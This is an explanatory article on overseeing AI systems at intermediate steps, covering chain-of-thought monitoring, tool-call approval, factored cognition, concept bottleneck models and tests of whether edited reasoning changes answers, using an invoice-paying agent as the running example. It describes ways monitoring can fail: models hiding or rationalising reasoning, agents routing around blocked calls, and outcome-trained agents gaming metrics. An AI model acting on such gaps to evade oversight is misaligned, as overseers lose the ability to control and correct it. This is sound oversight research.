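# Human control of AI computation through intervention at intermediate steps

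## What it means to control a computation at its intermediate steps

Human control at intermediate steps is a way of overseeing AI systems that reach a result through stages people can read, such as written reasoning, checklist entries, lines of a program or requests to other software. A person, or a program acting on a person's behalf, examines one stage before the next begins and can stop it, change it or have the system do it again. The usual alternative is to judge a system by its final result, which works well enough for an essay that the reader can throw away but badly for a bank transfer, which may be hard to undo.

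Researchers began to propose such methods for language models around 2021, mostly for future, more powerful systems. As of 2026, the common tools for building AI agents offer some of them as ordinary settings. How much control these methods give depends on whether the steps people can read are the ones that produce the result, which is hard to tell from outside.

### Language models, agents and tool calls

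A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run, called a forward pass, takes the input through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic. The intermediate values are long lists of numbers that people cannot simply read as reasons.

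A chain of thought is text that the model writes before its answer. *Thinking*, a guide from Anthropic for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that a model that answers in a single pass has no scratch work and no chance to change its approach halfway. With a chain of thought, each token is the output of one forward pass and part of the input to all the later ones. A person can therefore intervene by editing the text, which changes the input to the later passes.

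There is also reason to expect some of the important work to appear in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, argues that the architecture limits how much a model can compute internally, so a sufficiently complicated computation has to pass through written tokens. The speaker adds that, in practice, models often fail to keep information out of their chain of thought when instructed to. The argument from architecture covers only hard computations, though. A model could make a simple decision, such as paying a forged invoice, without writing anything about the forgery.

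An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by using other software. It does this by writing tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and supply its inputs, such as the account number and amount for a payment. The model only writes the request. A separate program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. Every tool call therefore leaves a gap between the request and its effect, whether or not anyone planned to supervise the agent. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, a model can find and call tools on its own. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call but does not require any particular form of human involvement.

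### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an agent handle its supplier invoices. On each run the agent reads the inbox, extracts the supplier, amount, bank account and due date from every invoice, decides which invoices are due, drafts the payments and sends them.

One morning, the agent misreads a badly scanned invoice from a print shop and records $48,000 instead of $4,800. The same morning, a fraudulent email that appears to come from the company's cleaning firm asks for payment to a new bank account. A clerk who looks at the invoice can see the right figure at once, but may see only that something is off about the email, and won't know which account is right until somebody telephones the cleaning firm.

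### What turns a step into a lever

A lever is a point between steps where a person or program can change what the system does next. This overseer must be able to read the step and either rewrite or veto it. Something later must also depend on the step, or changing it makes no difference.

An AI system's run can be written as steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ followed by a result y. An overseer can intervene by replacing step sᵢ with another text s′ᵢ, keeping the earlier steps and having the system recompute the later ones. The replacement gives the overseer some control over y only if it changes the probabilities of the possible results. To steer the result, the overseer also needs to know in which direction those probabilities will change.

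The effect of a tool call depends on the intermediate program that forwards it. If that program forwards nothing to the bank, no money moves, whatever the model wrote beforehand, assuming the agent has no other route to the bank. By contrast, experiments are needed to establish whether a model's answer depends on its written thoughts. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) calls chain of thought a critical intervention point, but the known failures it lists include a model writing a plausible explanation backward from an answer it had already reached.

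Whether a correction takes effect also depends on what information the system passes to the next step. Suppose the clerk corrects the print shop's amount in the extraction record. If the next step receives only that record, it has no other figure to use, so the correction is sure to reach the payment. If it also receives the original email with the bad scan, the model may read the scan again and arrive back at $48,000.

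A step can also be useful to read even if changing it would not change what the model does. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* accepts that a chain of thought is not a model's full computation, but argues that for most practical purposes this need not matter, as long as an observer can tell from the text what the model is going to do, such as whether it will cause harm. For example, the agent might write "new account looks odd, pay anyway" and then draft the payment to the fraudster. Deleting that sentence might have no effect, but a monitor that reads it can still block the payment one step later, where a veto is certain to work.

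In practice, a company that pays to use a model may have less access to its intermediate steps than it supposes. Customers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface never receive the raw chain of thought. They get at most a summary written by a different model, and the newest models return no reasoning text at all unless the customer asks for it. The reasoning is sent in encrypted form, and customers have to send it back unchanged with the next request. Where the readable text is left out, a customer can type something into the empty field, but the server ignores it and restores the original reasoning from the encrypted copy.

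In 2026 Anthropic added a further restriction. According to its *Preserved thinking*, the interface for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 now returns an error if a customer has altered the instructions, tools or messages that came before an earlier piece of reasoning. Customers can choose to have that piece of reasoning dropped instead, and the model then continues without it. The restriction is meant to hinder distillation, the unauthorized training of a rival model on another model's output, because users could edit the earlier conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits also have legitimate uses and offers substitutes for the common ones. The invoice company can still hold back a tool call or divide the task into separate pieces, but only the firm that runs the model could intervene in the reasoning itself.

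### What an overseer can do with a lever

The simplest operation is to pause the computation. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a widely used kit for building agents, describes a component that compares each tool call with the developer's policy. If the policy requires a human decision, the component halts the run and saves its state so that the run can resume later from the same point. The person may then approve the call, edit it, reject it with an explanation that goes back to the agent, or answer in the tool's place. In LangChain's example of an edit, the person changes the recipient of an email before it is sent.

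A program can do much of this without a person. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, lets users attach programs called hooks that run at fixed moments, including just before a tool call. One example in the documentation is a hook that searches each command for the instruction to delete a whole directory without asking. If the hook finds that instruction, it returns a denial, and Claude Code blocks the command and gives the model the reason. A hook can also rewrite the call, have Claude Code ask the user, or use a language model to make the decision. A hook that sends the check to an outside server does not stop the agent when that server is unreachable, and Anthropic advises users who need a firm prohibition to set it in the permission system instead.

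Resampling means discarding a step and having the model produce another from the same starting point. The second attempt can differ from the first because the software picks tokens partly at random. Rolling back means returning to an earlier saved state and rerunning everything after it. Escalating means handing the decision to someone with more authority or knowledge. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, lists payments, deletions and messages to outsiders among the high-stakes operations that need this sort of oversight.

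In the invoice run the operations could act as follows.

| Step | What the record holds | What an overseer could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | The messages the agent opened | Block messages from unknown senders |
| Extract amounts | Supplier, amount, account and due date | Edit $48,000 to $4,800, or resample the reading of the scan and compare |
| Decide what is due | The chain of thought and a list of invoices to pay | Pause for a look at the list, or roll back to the extraction if an amount is wrong |
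| Draft payments | Tool calls that have not yet run | Block an account that is missing from the supplier register, or escalate to the finance manager |
| Send payments | The bank's confirmation | Ask the bank to recall the money |

The bottom row is a warning that rolling back restores the agent's state but not the bank's. For anything irreversible, useful interventions must therefore come before the last step.

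Prohibiting a step is easier to get right than correcting it. To correct the print shop's amount, the clerk has to know the right figure and the agent has to go on to use it, whereas prohibiting the transfer to the cleaning firm's supposed new account only requires recognizing that the transfer is unacceptable. But prohibition leaves the cleaning firm unpaid, and an agent that learns why its call failed may look for another way to complete the task, which could be a better way or merely one that the rule does not cover. Resampling falls between the two, because the overseer rejects a step but relies on the model to produce a better one.

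### Four early proposals

In 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, announced its Visible Thoughts Project to test whether training language models to produce visible thoughts would make them easier to understand. The test case was a text adventure, in which a player types actions and the model narrates what happens. MIRI wanted people to write such games together with the thoughts behind each passage. In the published sample, one of the thoughts is that a character called Morven is a Fire mage, and in the next passage another student says that a shout sounded like Morven, a first-year Fire mage. If the thoughts shaped the story as intended, someone who disliked the story could edit the thoughts and get a different one "in a controllable way."

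The plan was to train the model to predict the next thought from the recent history of the game, and separately to write the next passage from that history plus the thought. Since the model still received the history when writing the passage, it could ignore the thought, just as the invoice agent can ignore a corrected record while the original email is in view. Editing the thoughts would have tested whether the model relied on them. MIRI estimated that the data would require about 100 games of 1,000 steps each, or 30 million words and 20 years of an author's work, and set aside $1.2 million for prizes. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, did not have much hope for safety plans that depend on readable thoughts, but wanted evidence about how far they could go. The project had shut down by the end of May 2024.

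*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), from the machine learning lab Ought, starts from the structure of the task rather than from a model's notes. It defines an outcome-based system as one that learns end to end, with people supervising only the final results. A process-based system consists of "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps." For example, deciding whether to take iron supplements involves clarifying the question, searching for studies, checking whether each was a randomized trial and whether its subjects resemble the person asking, discarding studies that fail these checks, and summarizing the rest. Each step is a small task with its own input and output, which a person can demonstrate, check or redo.

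Ought gave two reasons for preferring such systems. First, long-range forecasts and policy decisions provide little outcome data to learn from, so people have to rely on a sound procedure. Second, a system that nobody trains on outcomes has no outcome measure to game, whereas an invoice agent rewarded in training for few supplier complaints might learn to pay every invoice, including forged ones. Ought also acknowledged the pressure to train on outcomes. Once developers track an overall score, they can nearly always improve it by tuning all the parts together, but the parts then lose the separate meanings that made them checkable.

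The lab built its research assistant, Elicit, on this principle. A related idea has been applied to training models. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that feedback on each step of a mathematical solution led to significantly better results than feedback on the final answer alone. This is some evidence that checking steps doesn't have to reduce performance, although steps in mathematics are unusually easy to check.

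In *Externalized reasoning oversight* (August 2022), Tamera Lanham asked what it would take to rely on a chain of thought left as one continuous text from one model. Lanham set three conditions, each a research program. Researchers would need tests of whether a model's written reasoning is authentic, meaning that reasoning they disapprove of could not go undetected. They would need to build models that pass these tests, perhaps by using fewer layers, so that a model can do less in a single pass and has to write more down. And they would need to oversee the reasoning. For a model in use, automated tools would scan the reasoning before any action follows from it, and would block the action and raise an alarm if the reasoning was unacceptable.

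MIRI wanted to edit the thought to redirect the story, whereas Lanham would read the thought and stop the act. Lanham's approach needs only a sentence that reveals a bad intention, even if rewriting that sentence would not remove the intention. Lanham also considered training models to reason acceptably, but warned that they might learn to hide their reasoning instead. A plan can also do harm without any step that mentions harm, and monitoring would miss such a plan. The first condition proved to be an obstacle. In July 2023 *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a post presenting two papers from Anthropic, reported that language models sometimes ignore the reasoning they have written, depending on the task and the size of the model.

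Ought answered Lanham's proposal with its own standard, that reasoning people can oversee should be legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. The invoice agent's reasoning is legible if a clerk can follow why an invoice is on the list, complete if the record includes every consideration that affected the list, and causally responsible if the recorded reasons put the invoice there rather than being added later to justify the choice. Legibility and causal responsibility match two of the requirements for a lever, reading and dependence. Completeness is an additional requirement, because a clerk can correct an amount without a full record of the agent's reasons but needs one to rule out unrecorded influences. To secure completeness and causal responsibility, Ought broke the reasoning into steps that do not share the larger context, so that each step has only its stated input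 to work from. Ought also wanted the results to match those of end-to-end systems, which is demanding because many decisions are easier to make than to explain.

Conjecture, an AI company, proposed Cognitive Emulation in 2023 with the broader aim of building systems whose abilities people could predict and keep within a roughly human range, using parts that reason as a person would. Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing why. It considered some Magic unavoidable but wanted designers to use little of it and mark where it is, much as the programming language Rust makes programmers label code in which its safety guarantees do not hold. An invoice system built this way might use a neural network to read the scans and ordinary code to compare dates and add up sums.

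The other three proposals are about making reasoning readable, whereas this one is mainly about limiting what the unreadable parts can do. Conjecture's test for success was whether these systems could replace people, in any scheme that relies on them, without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. It conceded that this route was slower than building ever larger networks and that a careless or malicious user could still cause disaster. It also withheld most of the technical details, saying that other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. Outsiders therefore had design goals but little they could test.

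## Ways of cutting a computation into steps people can read

The interventions an overseer can make depend on where the designer cut the work into steps. The designer could structure the invoice agent's morning of work as one stretch of written reasoning, a series of separate model calls, a form with fields to fill in, a short program, or a neural network with a layer of named quantities in the middle.

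| Form | What goes in | What comes out | What an overseer can edit | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form chain of thought | The whole inbox and the instructions | Reasoning text, then a list of payments | Any sentence, if the overseer runs the model | How the model picks each token, and whether the list depends on the text |
| Separate calls | One invoice, or one question about it | A short answer for the next call | The question or the answer | Everything inside a single call |
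| Checklist or query | An invoice and a fixed form, or a need for information | Filled-in fields, or a search request | Any field or search term | How the model chose each entry |
| Program | A task, from which a model or a person writes code | Lines of code and the values they return | Any line or value | Why a model wrote those lines, and any line that itself calls a model |
| Layer of named concepts | A scan or a text | A number for each concept, then a prediction | Any of those numbers | How the network arrives at the numbers, and what else they carry |

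### Continuous reasoning and separate calls

A free-form chain of thought has no built-in division into steps. A reader can treat each sentence as a step, but the model can still use the original input when it writes the next one, and some of its reasoning may never appear in the text. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues point out in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) that readers can't verify from the text that the answer depended on the reasoning before it.

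Using separate model calls avoids this problem. One call writes the reasoning, and another receives it without any other information that would let it solve the task directly, so its answer must depend on that text. Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for the general idea of breaking a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own. A designer can choose the subtasks in advance, or the system can choose them as it goes, since splitting a task can itself be a subtask.

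At the invoice company, a reading call might take the print shop's scan and return a record of the supplier, amount, account and due date. A deciding call then gets only this record and today's date, and returns whether to pay now, so it has to use any correction the clerk makes in between. The clerk still can't see why the reading call turned $4,800 into $48,000. The separation is also incomplete if a sentence from the fraudulent email ends up in the supplier name field, because the deciding call then receives that sentence too.

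Splitting a task into separate model calls does not by itself isolate the calls from each other. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compares methods of decomposition on accuracy, tokens and number of calls. In it, a model writes a plan that lists each subtask and the earlier subtasks it depends on. An overseer who corrects a result can use this list to see which later steps to rerun. But the prompt for each subtask contains the original question as well as the earlier results, so the model may be able to ignore a corrected result and work from the question instead.

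### Repairing one step at a time

Ought tried separate calls on real work while building its research assistant, Elicit. A developer would start with a very simple program, run it on papers whose correct answers were known, find the step that failed, fix it and run the program again. The fix could be to split the step further, give it more context or reword its prompt.

The team built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) to find the failing steps. ICE records the inputs and outputs of functions in a Python program, including prompts and model replies. It shows the calls as a tree and as a sortable table, with the source code of the selected call alongside, and can handle runs with thousands of model calls.

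Two of the three tasks concerned randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign participants by chance to groups called arms. The program had to work out whether a trial used a placebo and what the placebo was. It also had to list a paper's experiments and their arms, and report how well the participants in each arm had kept to the treatment. The third task used QASPER, a collection of questions about papers on language processing. In the starting version, a small model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and a language model answered from the top one. Reppert and colleagues report these scores on papers they had held back for testing:

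| Task | Test cases | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the arms | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Describe adherence to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The developers used the intermediate results to find what to repair. All 14 trials that the starting version misclassified had a placebo, and in each case the ranking step had missed the paragraph that stated this most clearly. The developers therefore applied the question to every paragraph and combined the answers. For adherence, the score reached only 77% even with a perfect choice of paragraphs, so the answering step also needed work, and they gave it examples of questions that experts had answered.

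The records also led the developers to correct their own ideas. One branch of the new placebo program imitated how they read a paper, by listing the arms and checking whether any looked like a placebo, but it contributed almost nothing. A plain keyword search did nearly as well as the full program at detecting placebos (94%), although it described only 10% of them correctly.

This is good evidence that readable steps help developers find faults. It is weaker evidence about overseeing a system in use, because the developers always had the right answers for comparison and repaired the program between runs instead of correcting a step before it took effect. Correct steps may also not be enough to produce a correct final answer. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that models gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions for which they had answered every subquestion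 correctly.

### A million separate calls

A later system, MAKER, takes the approach to an extreme. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves. In earlier experiments cited in the paper, leading reasoning models working alone rarely got beyond five or six disks.

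MAKER makes a separate model call for each move. Each call receives a general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting positions. The system samples several answers and accepts one when it is three votes ahead of any other. It also throws away answers that are too long or in the wrong format. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model, it completed the puzzle without error.

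However, the people who designed the experiment supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and the rules of the puzzle fix the right answer to every step. Rules also settle some invoice work, such as comparing a due date with today's date, but they don't settle whether an email really comes from the cleaning firm. Voting helps only if the errors differ from one attempt to the next. One of the million steps needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason, and a model that misreads a bad scan may well misread it the same way every time.

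### Forms, queries and programs

A checklist or form fixes in advance what the model must report. Ought gives the example of a search engine that rates each result by separate questions, such as whether its author is an expert in the field. An overseer can correct one entry without changing the others. But a form covers only what its designer thought of. If the invoice form has no field for whether an account is new, the clerk can't record the most important fact about the cleaning firm's email.

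A query is a request that other software carries out, such as a search of the supplier register. People can read and change the query before it runs, then compare it with the results. They can't see why the model chose those search terms or which others it rejected.

Fixed formats also help to catch reasoning errors, because a model that gets the format wrong has often made a mistake in its reasoning too. Developers often write software that repairs badly formatted answers. Meyerson and colleagues discarded such answers instead, and found that this reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. If a model puts a sentence in a field meant for an amount, the step should therefore probably be repeated, even if a program could extract a number from the sentence.

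Programs make the connections between steps explicit. In PAL, a 2022 system by Gao and colleagues, a language model hands its calculations over to a Python interpreter, which executes them exactly. A program for the invoice company could look like this:

```
record = read_invoice(scan)
is_due = record.due_date <= today
known  = record.account in supplier_register
if is_due and known: draft_payment(record)
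```

Only the first line needs a model. The others always give the same result for the same input, and the variable names show which later lines a correction will affect. If the clerk changes the amount in `record`, the draft payment will change too. Developers can also attach a policy check to the line that drafts the payment. If a model wrote the program, readers can't see its reasons for writing these lines, but they can still judge the lines themselves.

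*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) recommends moving everything that follows fixed rules into ordinary code and leaving only the rest to a model. Nine models, from a small one that runs on a local computer to one of the strongest available, scored the same on the subtasks this method produced, at about a tenth of the cost. Stronger models still did better on the one task the method could not break down. The method helps an overseer mainly by showing which steps need attention. Nobody needs to watch code compare two dates, so the overseer can spend that time on steps left to the model, such as reading scans.

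### Networks with a layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes the cut inside a neural network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give it the form

x → c = g(x) → y = f(c)

The input x might be an x-ray of a knee. The network g estimates a list of concepts c that people have chosen, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, and f uses these estimates to predict y, the severity of arthritis. Since f receives only c, the x-ray can affect the prediction only through the concept values.

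Suppose the invoice company uses such a model to score the risk of a payment, with three concepts: the account is new, the amount is unusual, and the sender's address does not match the supplier's. (The numbers are invented.) For the cleaning firm's email, g returns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. If f weights the concepts by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the risk is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.12. The company holds back only payments that score above 0.5, so this one would go through. The clerk looks in the supplier register, doesn't find the account, and sets the first concept to 1. The risk becomes 0.6 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.66, which stops the payment. The clerk needed to know only whether the account was in the register, not the right score.

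Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's estimates with the values that experts had recorded. On the knee x-rays, the model used ten concepts to predict severity on a scale from 0 to 3, and correcting just two of them reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped substantially on photographs of 200 species of birds, but a large gain required correcting several groups of related concepts, partly because the order of correction was random. The simulation assumed that the experts were never wrong. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports an experiment with human participants, in which the odds that people changed a concept were about five times as high when the model had the concepts wrong as when it had them right.

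The benefit depends on how developers train the two halves of the model. They can train g and f separately, or together to minimize the error in y plus λ times the error in the concepts. With a small λ, the model learns whatever concept values help the final prediction, even if they no longer match the concepts. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the knee x-rays, replacing the estimated concept values with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse.

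### Leakage

This problem is called leakage, which means that a concept value carries information beyond the concept it stands for. If the invoice model has no concept for duplicate invoices, training might lead g to return 0.1 for a familiar account and 0.3 for a familiar account whose owner often bills twice, and lead f to use the difference. A clerk who corrects 0.3 to 0 is right that the account is familiar, but also erases the only warning about duplicates.

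*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the grade of the tumor. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode clues about it in the value for the grade. If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

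Information can leak into a concept value from the final answer or from other concepts. Parisini and colleagues show both in a small artificial task in which the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present. When training put little weight on learning the concepts correctly, the value for one concept came to resemble the final answer more than the concept itself. They also attribute leakage to an incomplete list of concepts, values that can hold too much detail, and an f of the wrong form for the task. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts alone, since the extra accuracy must come from other information.

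One remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 and train f separately on the true values, which leaves no room for extra information but lowers accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that these models start with much lower accuracy than the less strict ones it proposes and improve slowly when people correct only a few concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that this trade-off is often unnecessary. When the list of concepts is incomplete, extra information can compensate for the missing ones, and several models designed to allow leakage respond to corrections as well as stricter models or better. This works if a correction doesn't change the values that carry the extra information, and if the information about each concept is in its own identifiable place. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based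 Models* (2026) examines cases where correcting only some of the concepts does harm.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they want different things from the concepts. A clerk who needs corrections to work can accept benign leakage, but an auditor who needs to know every reason for a decision can't, since part of the reason is in a form nobody can read. Either could test the model by deliberately entering wrong concept values. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to these wrong values, as well as to corrections.

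### Concept layers in language models

Language models are a harder case, because no short list of concepts could cover everything people write about. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs with over 33,000 named concepts. Just before the model chooses its words, it splits its internal state h into three parts:

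h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of many more unnamed ones that the model forms during training, and ε is the remainder. The last stage of the network is linear, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score of each possible word.

However, the remainder is defined as whatever k and u leave out, so the three parts always add up to h. The last stage of Steerling-8B therefore receives everything the network has computed, whereas f in the original design receives only the concepts. How much of the computation passes through the named concepts depends on training. Guide Labs tries to increase this share by randomly suppressing the remainder and penalizing overlap between the named and unnamed parts. To limit leakage, it also replaces some of the model's concept estimates with labels from the training data.

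A model's concept readings can also be misleading. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) studied models that write reviews with a requested sentiment, cuisine, tense and gender. One way to control such a model is to search for internal values that produce the requested concept readings. The search found such values, but the resulting reviews matched the request only 41% to 47% of the time, about the same as chance (42.5%). These values were three to seven times farther from those the model had seen in training than values that worked. Adding a small network that predicts the typical values for a requested combination raised the match rate to between 55% and 76%. An override therefore has to use values that real text could have produced, and a correct concept reading doesn't show that it has.

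Researchers can also steer an ordinary network, one with no concept layer, by estimating a direction in its internal state that corresponds to a concept and adding or subtracting it. An overseer who edits a step can replace its whole recorded output, whereas steering changes internal values that serve many purposes at once. Koh and colleagues note that even finding a direction that predicts a concept well is not enough to know how to change that concept alone. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) measured an overlap of about 0.50 between a model's representations of abortion and LGBTQ rights, compared with 0.19 for political leaning and sentiment, so steering one topic may well shift a related one. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) includes cases in which steering was so strong that the answer became nonsense, and goals, such as writing exactly three bullet points, that seem impossible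 to reach by steering.

### How large a step should be

Large steps hide more of the computation. If a single call reads the inbox and returns a list of payments, the clerk can check only the list. Splitting the call into smaller steps exposes more of the work, but a person or program has to check every step, and each step receives less information about the situation.

For automated checking, Meyerson and colleagues worked out what step size does to reliability and cost. Let p be the chance that a model gets one elementary step right, s the number of such steps in the task, m the number of steps in each call, and k the lead in votes that an answer needs. They assume that errors are independent and that the right answer competes with a single wrong one. The chance of completing the whole task without error is then

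P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]^(−s/m)

Without voting, a model that is right on 99% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If each call handles one step and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the model has a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves of the puzzle without an error. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

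The expected cost, where c is the cost of one step, is approximately

c · s · k / [pᵐ⁻¹ (2p − 1)]

The factor pᵐ⁻¹ makes calls that cover many steps expensive, because a vote counts for the right answer only if all m of its steps are right. At 99% accuracy per step and with the same required lead, doing a task in calls of 100 steps costs 2.7 times as much as doing it in calls of one step, and calls of 1,000 steps make it about 23,000 times as expensive.

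The formula includes the cost of computing but not human attention, which is a reason to use larger steps. A person who spent ten seconds on each move of the puzzle would need over 2,900 hours. Very small steps therefore suit automated checks, while people need larger steps or a way to look at only a few.

Small steps can also leave out information that a decision needs. A model call given only one invoice can't detect that the same invoice arrived last week. Elicit had this problem when it separated paragraphs from the papers they came from, since a paragraph might mention a trial arm without identifying the trial. When Reppert and colleagues had a model add the missing context in brackets, the score for listing experiments rose from 55% to 65%, but the score for adherence fell from 61% to 54% because the additions introduced more noise than useful context.

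Meyerson and colleagues think that giving each call a narrow view makes the system safer, because a call with little information and little control is easier to audit and contain, and independent calls have less opportunity to work together on something harmful. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, because a model solving a disk puzzle has no opportunity to do harm. For invoices, a sensible step is one that the clerk can check against a document without redoing the work, with everything needed to judge it in view. Reading one invoice would then be one step, and comparing it with earlier invoices from the same supplier would be another.

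### What readable steps cost in performance

The measured effect on performance varies. On the knee x-rays, the concept models did slightly better than an ordinary network, with typical errors of 0.418 to 0.435 compared with 0.441. On the birds, models with separately trained halves misidentified 24% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In their smaller experiments, the loss in performance from adding the concept layer did not grow with model size.

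Separate calls even improved the results in Elicit, but this was with 2022 models, which could not use a long paper well in a single call. Reppert and colleagues thought stepwise methods were ahead for that reason, and expected end-to-end training to overtake them unless the tools for building stepwise methods improved. Ought had already pointed out that end-to-end training replaced earlier structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

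Ought's deeper worry is that parts tuned together for an overall score lose their separate meanings. It gives the example of MuZero, a program that taught itself to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. MuZero's developers trained all its networks jointly to win, including one that appears to predict how the game will continue. That network's predictions therefore need not correspond to anything a player would recognize, even though it looks like a readable model of the world.

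In the bird experiment, training the two halves together reduced the error from 24% to 19.9%, most of the way to the ordinary network's, but correcting the model's concepts no longer improved its predictions. When Koh and colleagues had f use probabilities instead of raw scores, corrections helped again, but the error rose by 2.5 percentage points to 22.4%. The invoice company faces the same trade-off if it tunes the reading and deciding steps together to reduce late payments. The record between them would still have a field called "amount," but the company would have to test again whether correcting that field changes what the agent pays.

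## Whether editing a step changes the outcome

Whether correcting an amount changes a payment is a question about causal mediation, which means that one thing affects another through something in between. Call the agent's input X, the intermediate step M and the final answer Y. For the invoice agent, X is the scan and the emails, M is the extraction record, and Y is the payment. X can affect Y by two routes:

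X → M → Y

X → Y

The agent takes the second route if it goes back to the scan. M is a mediator to the extent that the effect of X goes through it.

If the record and the payment are both $48,000, the agent could have taken the amount from the record or directly from the scan. To find out which, the clerk can replace the record with an edited version, M*, leave the scan unchanged, and see whether the payment changes to match.

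This test requires knowing what the answer Y should become after the edit, which is often unclear with free-form reasoning. If someone replaces one sentence in a page of reasoning and the model's answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the edit, or the rest of the page may contain enough other reasons for the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule C computes the answer from the intermediate step, so each edited step M* has exactly one correct answer, C(M*).

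### Twelve models and four tasks

The tasks come from four existing benchmarks. In RiceChem, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by filling in a true-or-false checklist of six to eight items. In AVeriTeC, it checks a public claim by answering up to seven yes-or-no questions. In TabFact, it writes a query that tests a statement against a table. In CRUXEval, it writes a trace that lists the value of each variable line by line to predict what a short Python function returns.

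Each model first wrote the intermediate step and the answer. If the step was wrong, the experimenters replaced it with the right one (a "correction"). If it was right, they put in an error that should change the answer (a "counterfactual edit"). The model then saw the original task again, followed by the edited step, presented as the model's own, and only had to add the answer. The model could therefore still answer directly from the task, without using the edited step.

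Somov and colleagues use two measures of faithfulness. The first, F_ID, is the share of cases in which the model's original answer follows from its own intermediate step. The second, F_Strong, also requires the new answer to follow from the edited step:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ*) = yᵢ*]

Here N is the number of cases, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two measures is the share of cases in which a model looked consistent before the step was edited but not after.

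One chemistry question asks why each successive electron takes more energy to remove from a silicon atom. For one student's answer, the model Qwen-3 8B marked seven of the eight checklist items true. The grade is the number of true items, and the model gave a 7. The experimenters then changed one item to false, the one on whether the student had correctly related potential energy to ionization energy. The model gave a 6, so this case counts toward both measures.

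For a weaker answer to the same question, the model marked four items true but gave a grade of 6. When the experimenters supplied the correct checklist, which has only two true items, the model gave a 2. The paper rightly presents this as a successful correction, but it also describes the model's first checklist as supporting a 6, when four true items imply a 4. The case therefore fails both measures as defined above, even though the edit worked. A low F_Strong can mean either that a model ignores edits or that its original answers did not follow from its own steps.

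The averages below cover all twelve models, which have between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The last two columns are for the largest model, Qwen3-235B.

| Task | F_ID, average | F_Strong, average | F_ID, largest model | F_Strong, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers (RiceChem) | 63% | 46% | 83% | 70% |
| Checking claims (AVeriTeC) | 70% | 46% | 45% | 10% |
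| Testing statements against tables (TabFact) | 29% | 22% | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting program output (CRUXEval) | 46% | 23% | 74% | 16% |

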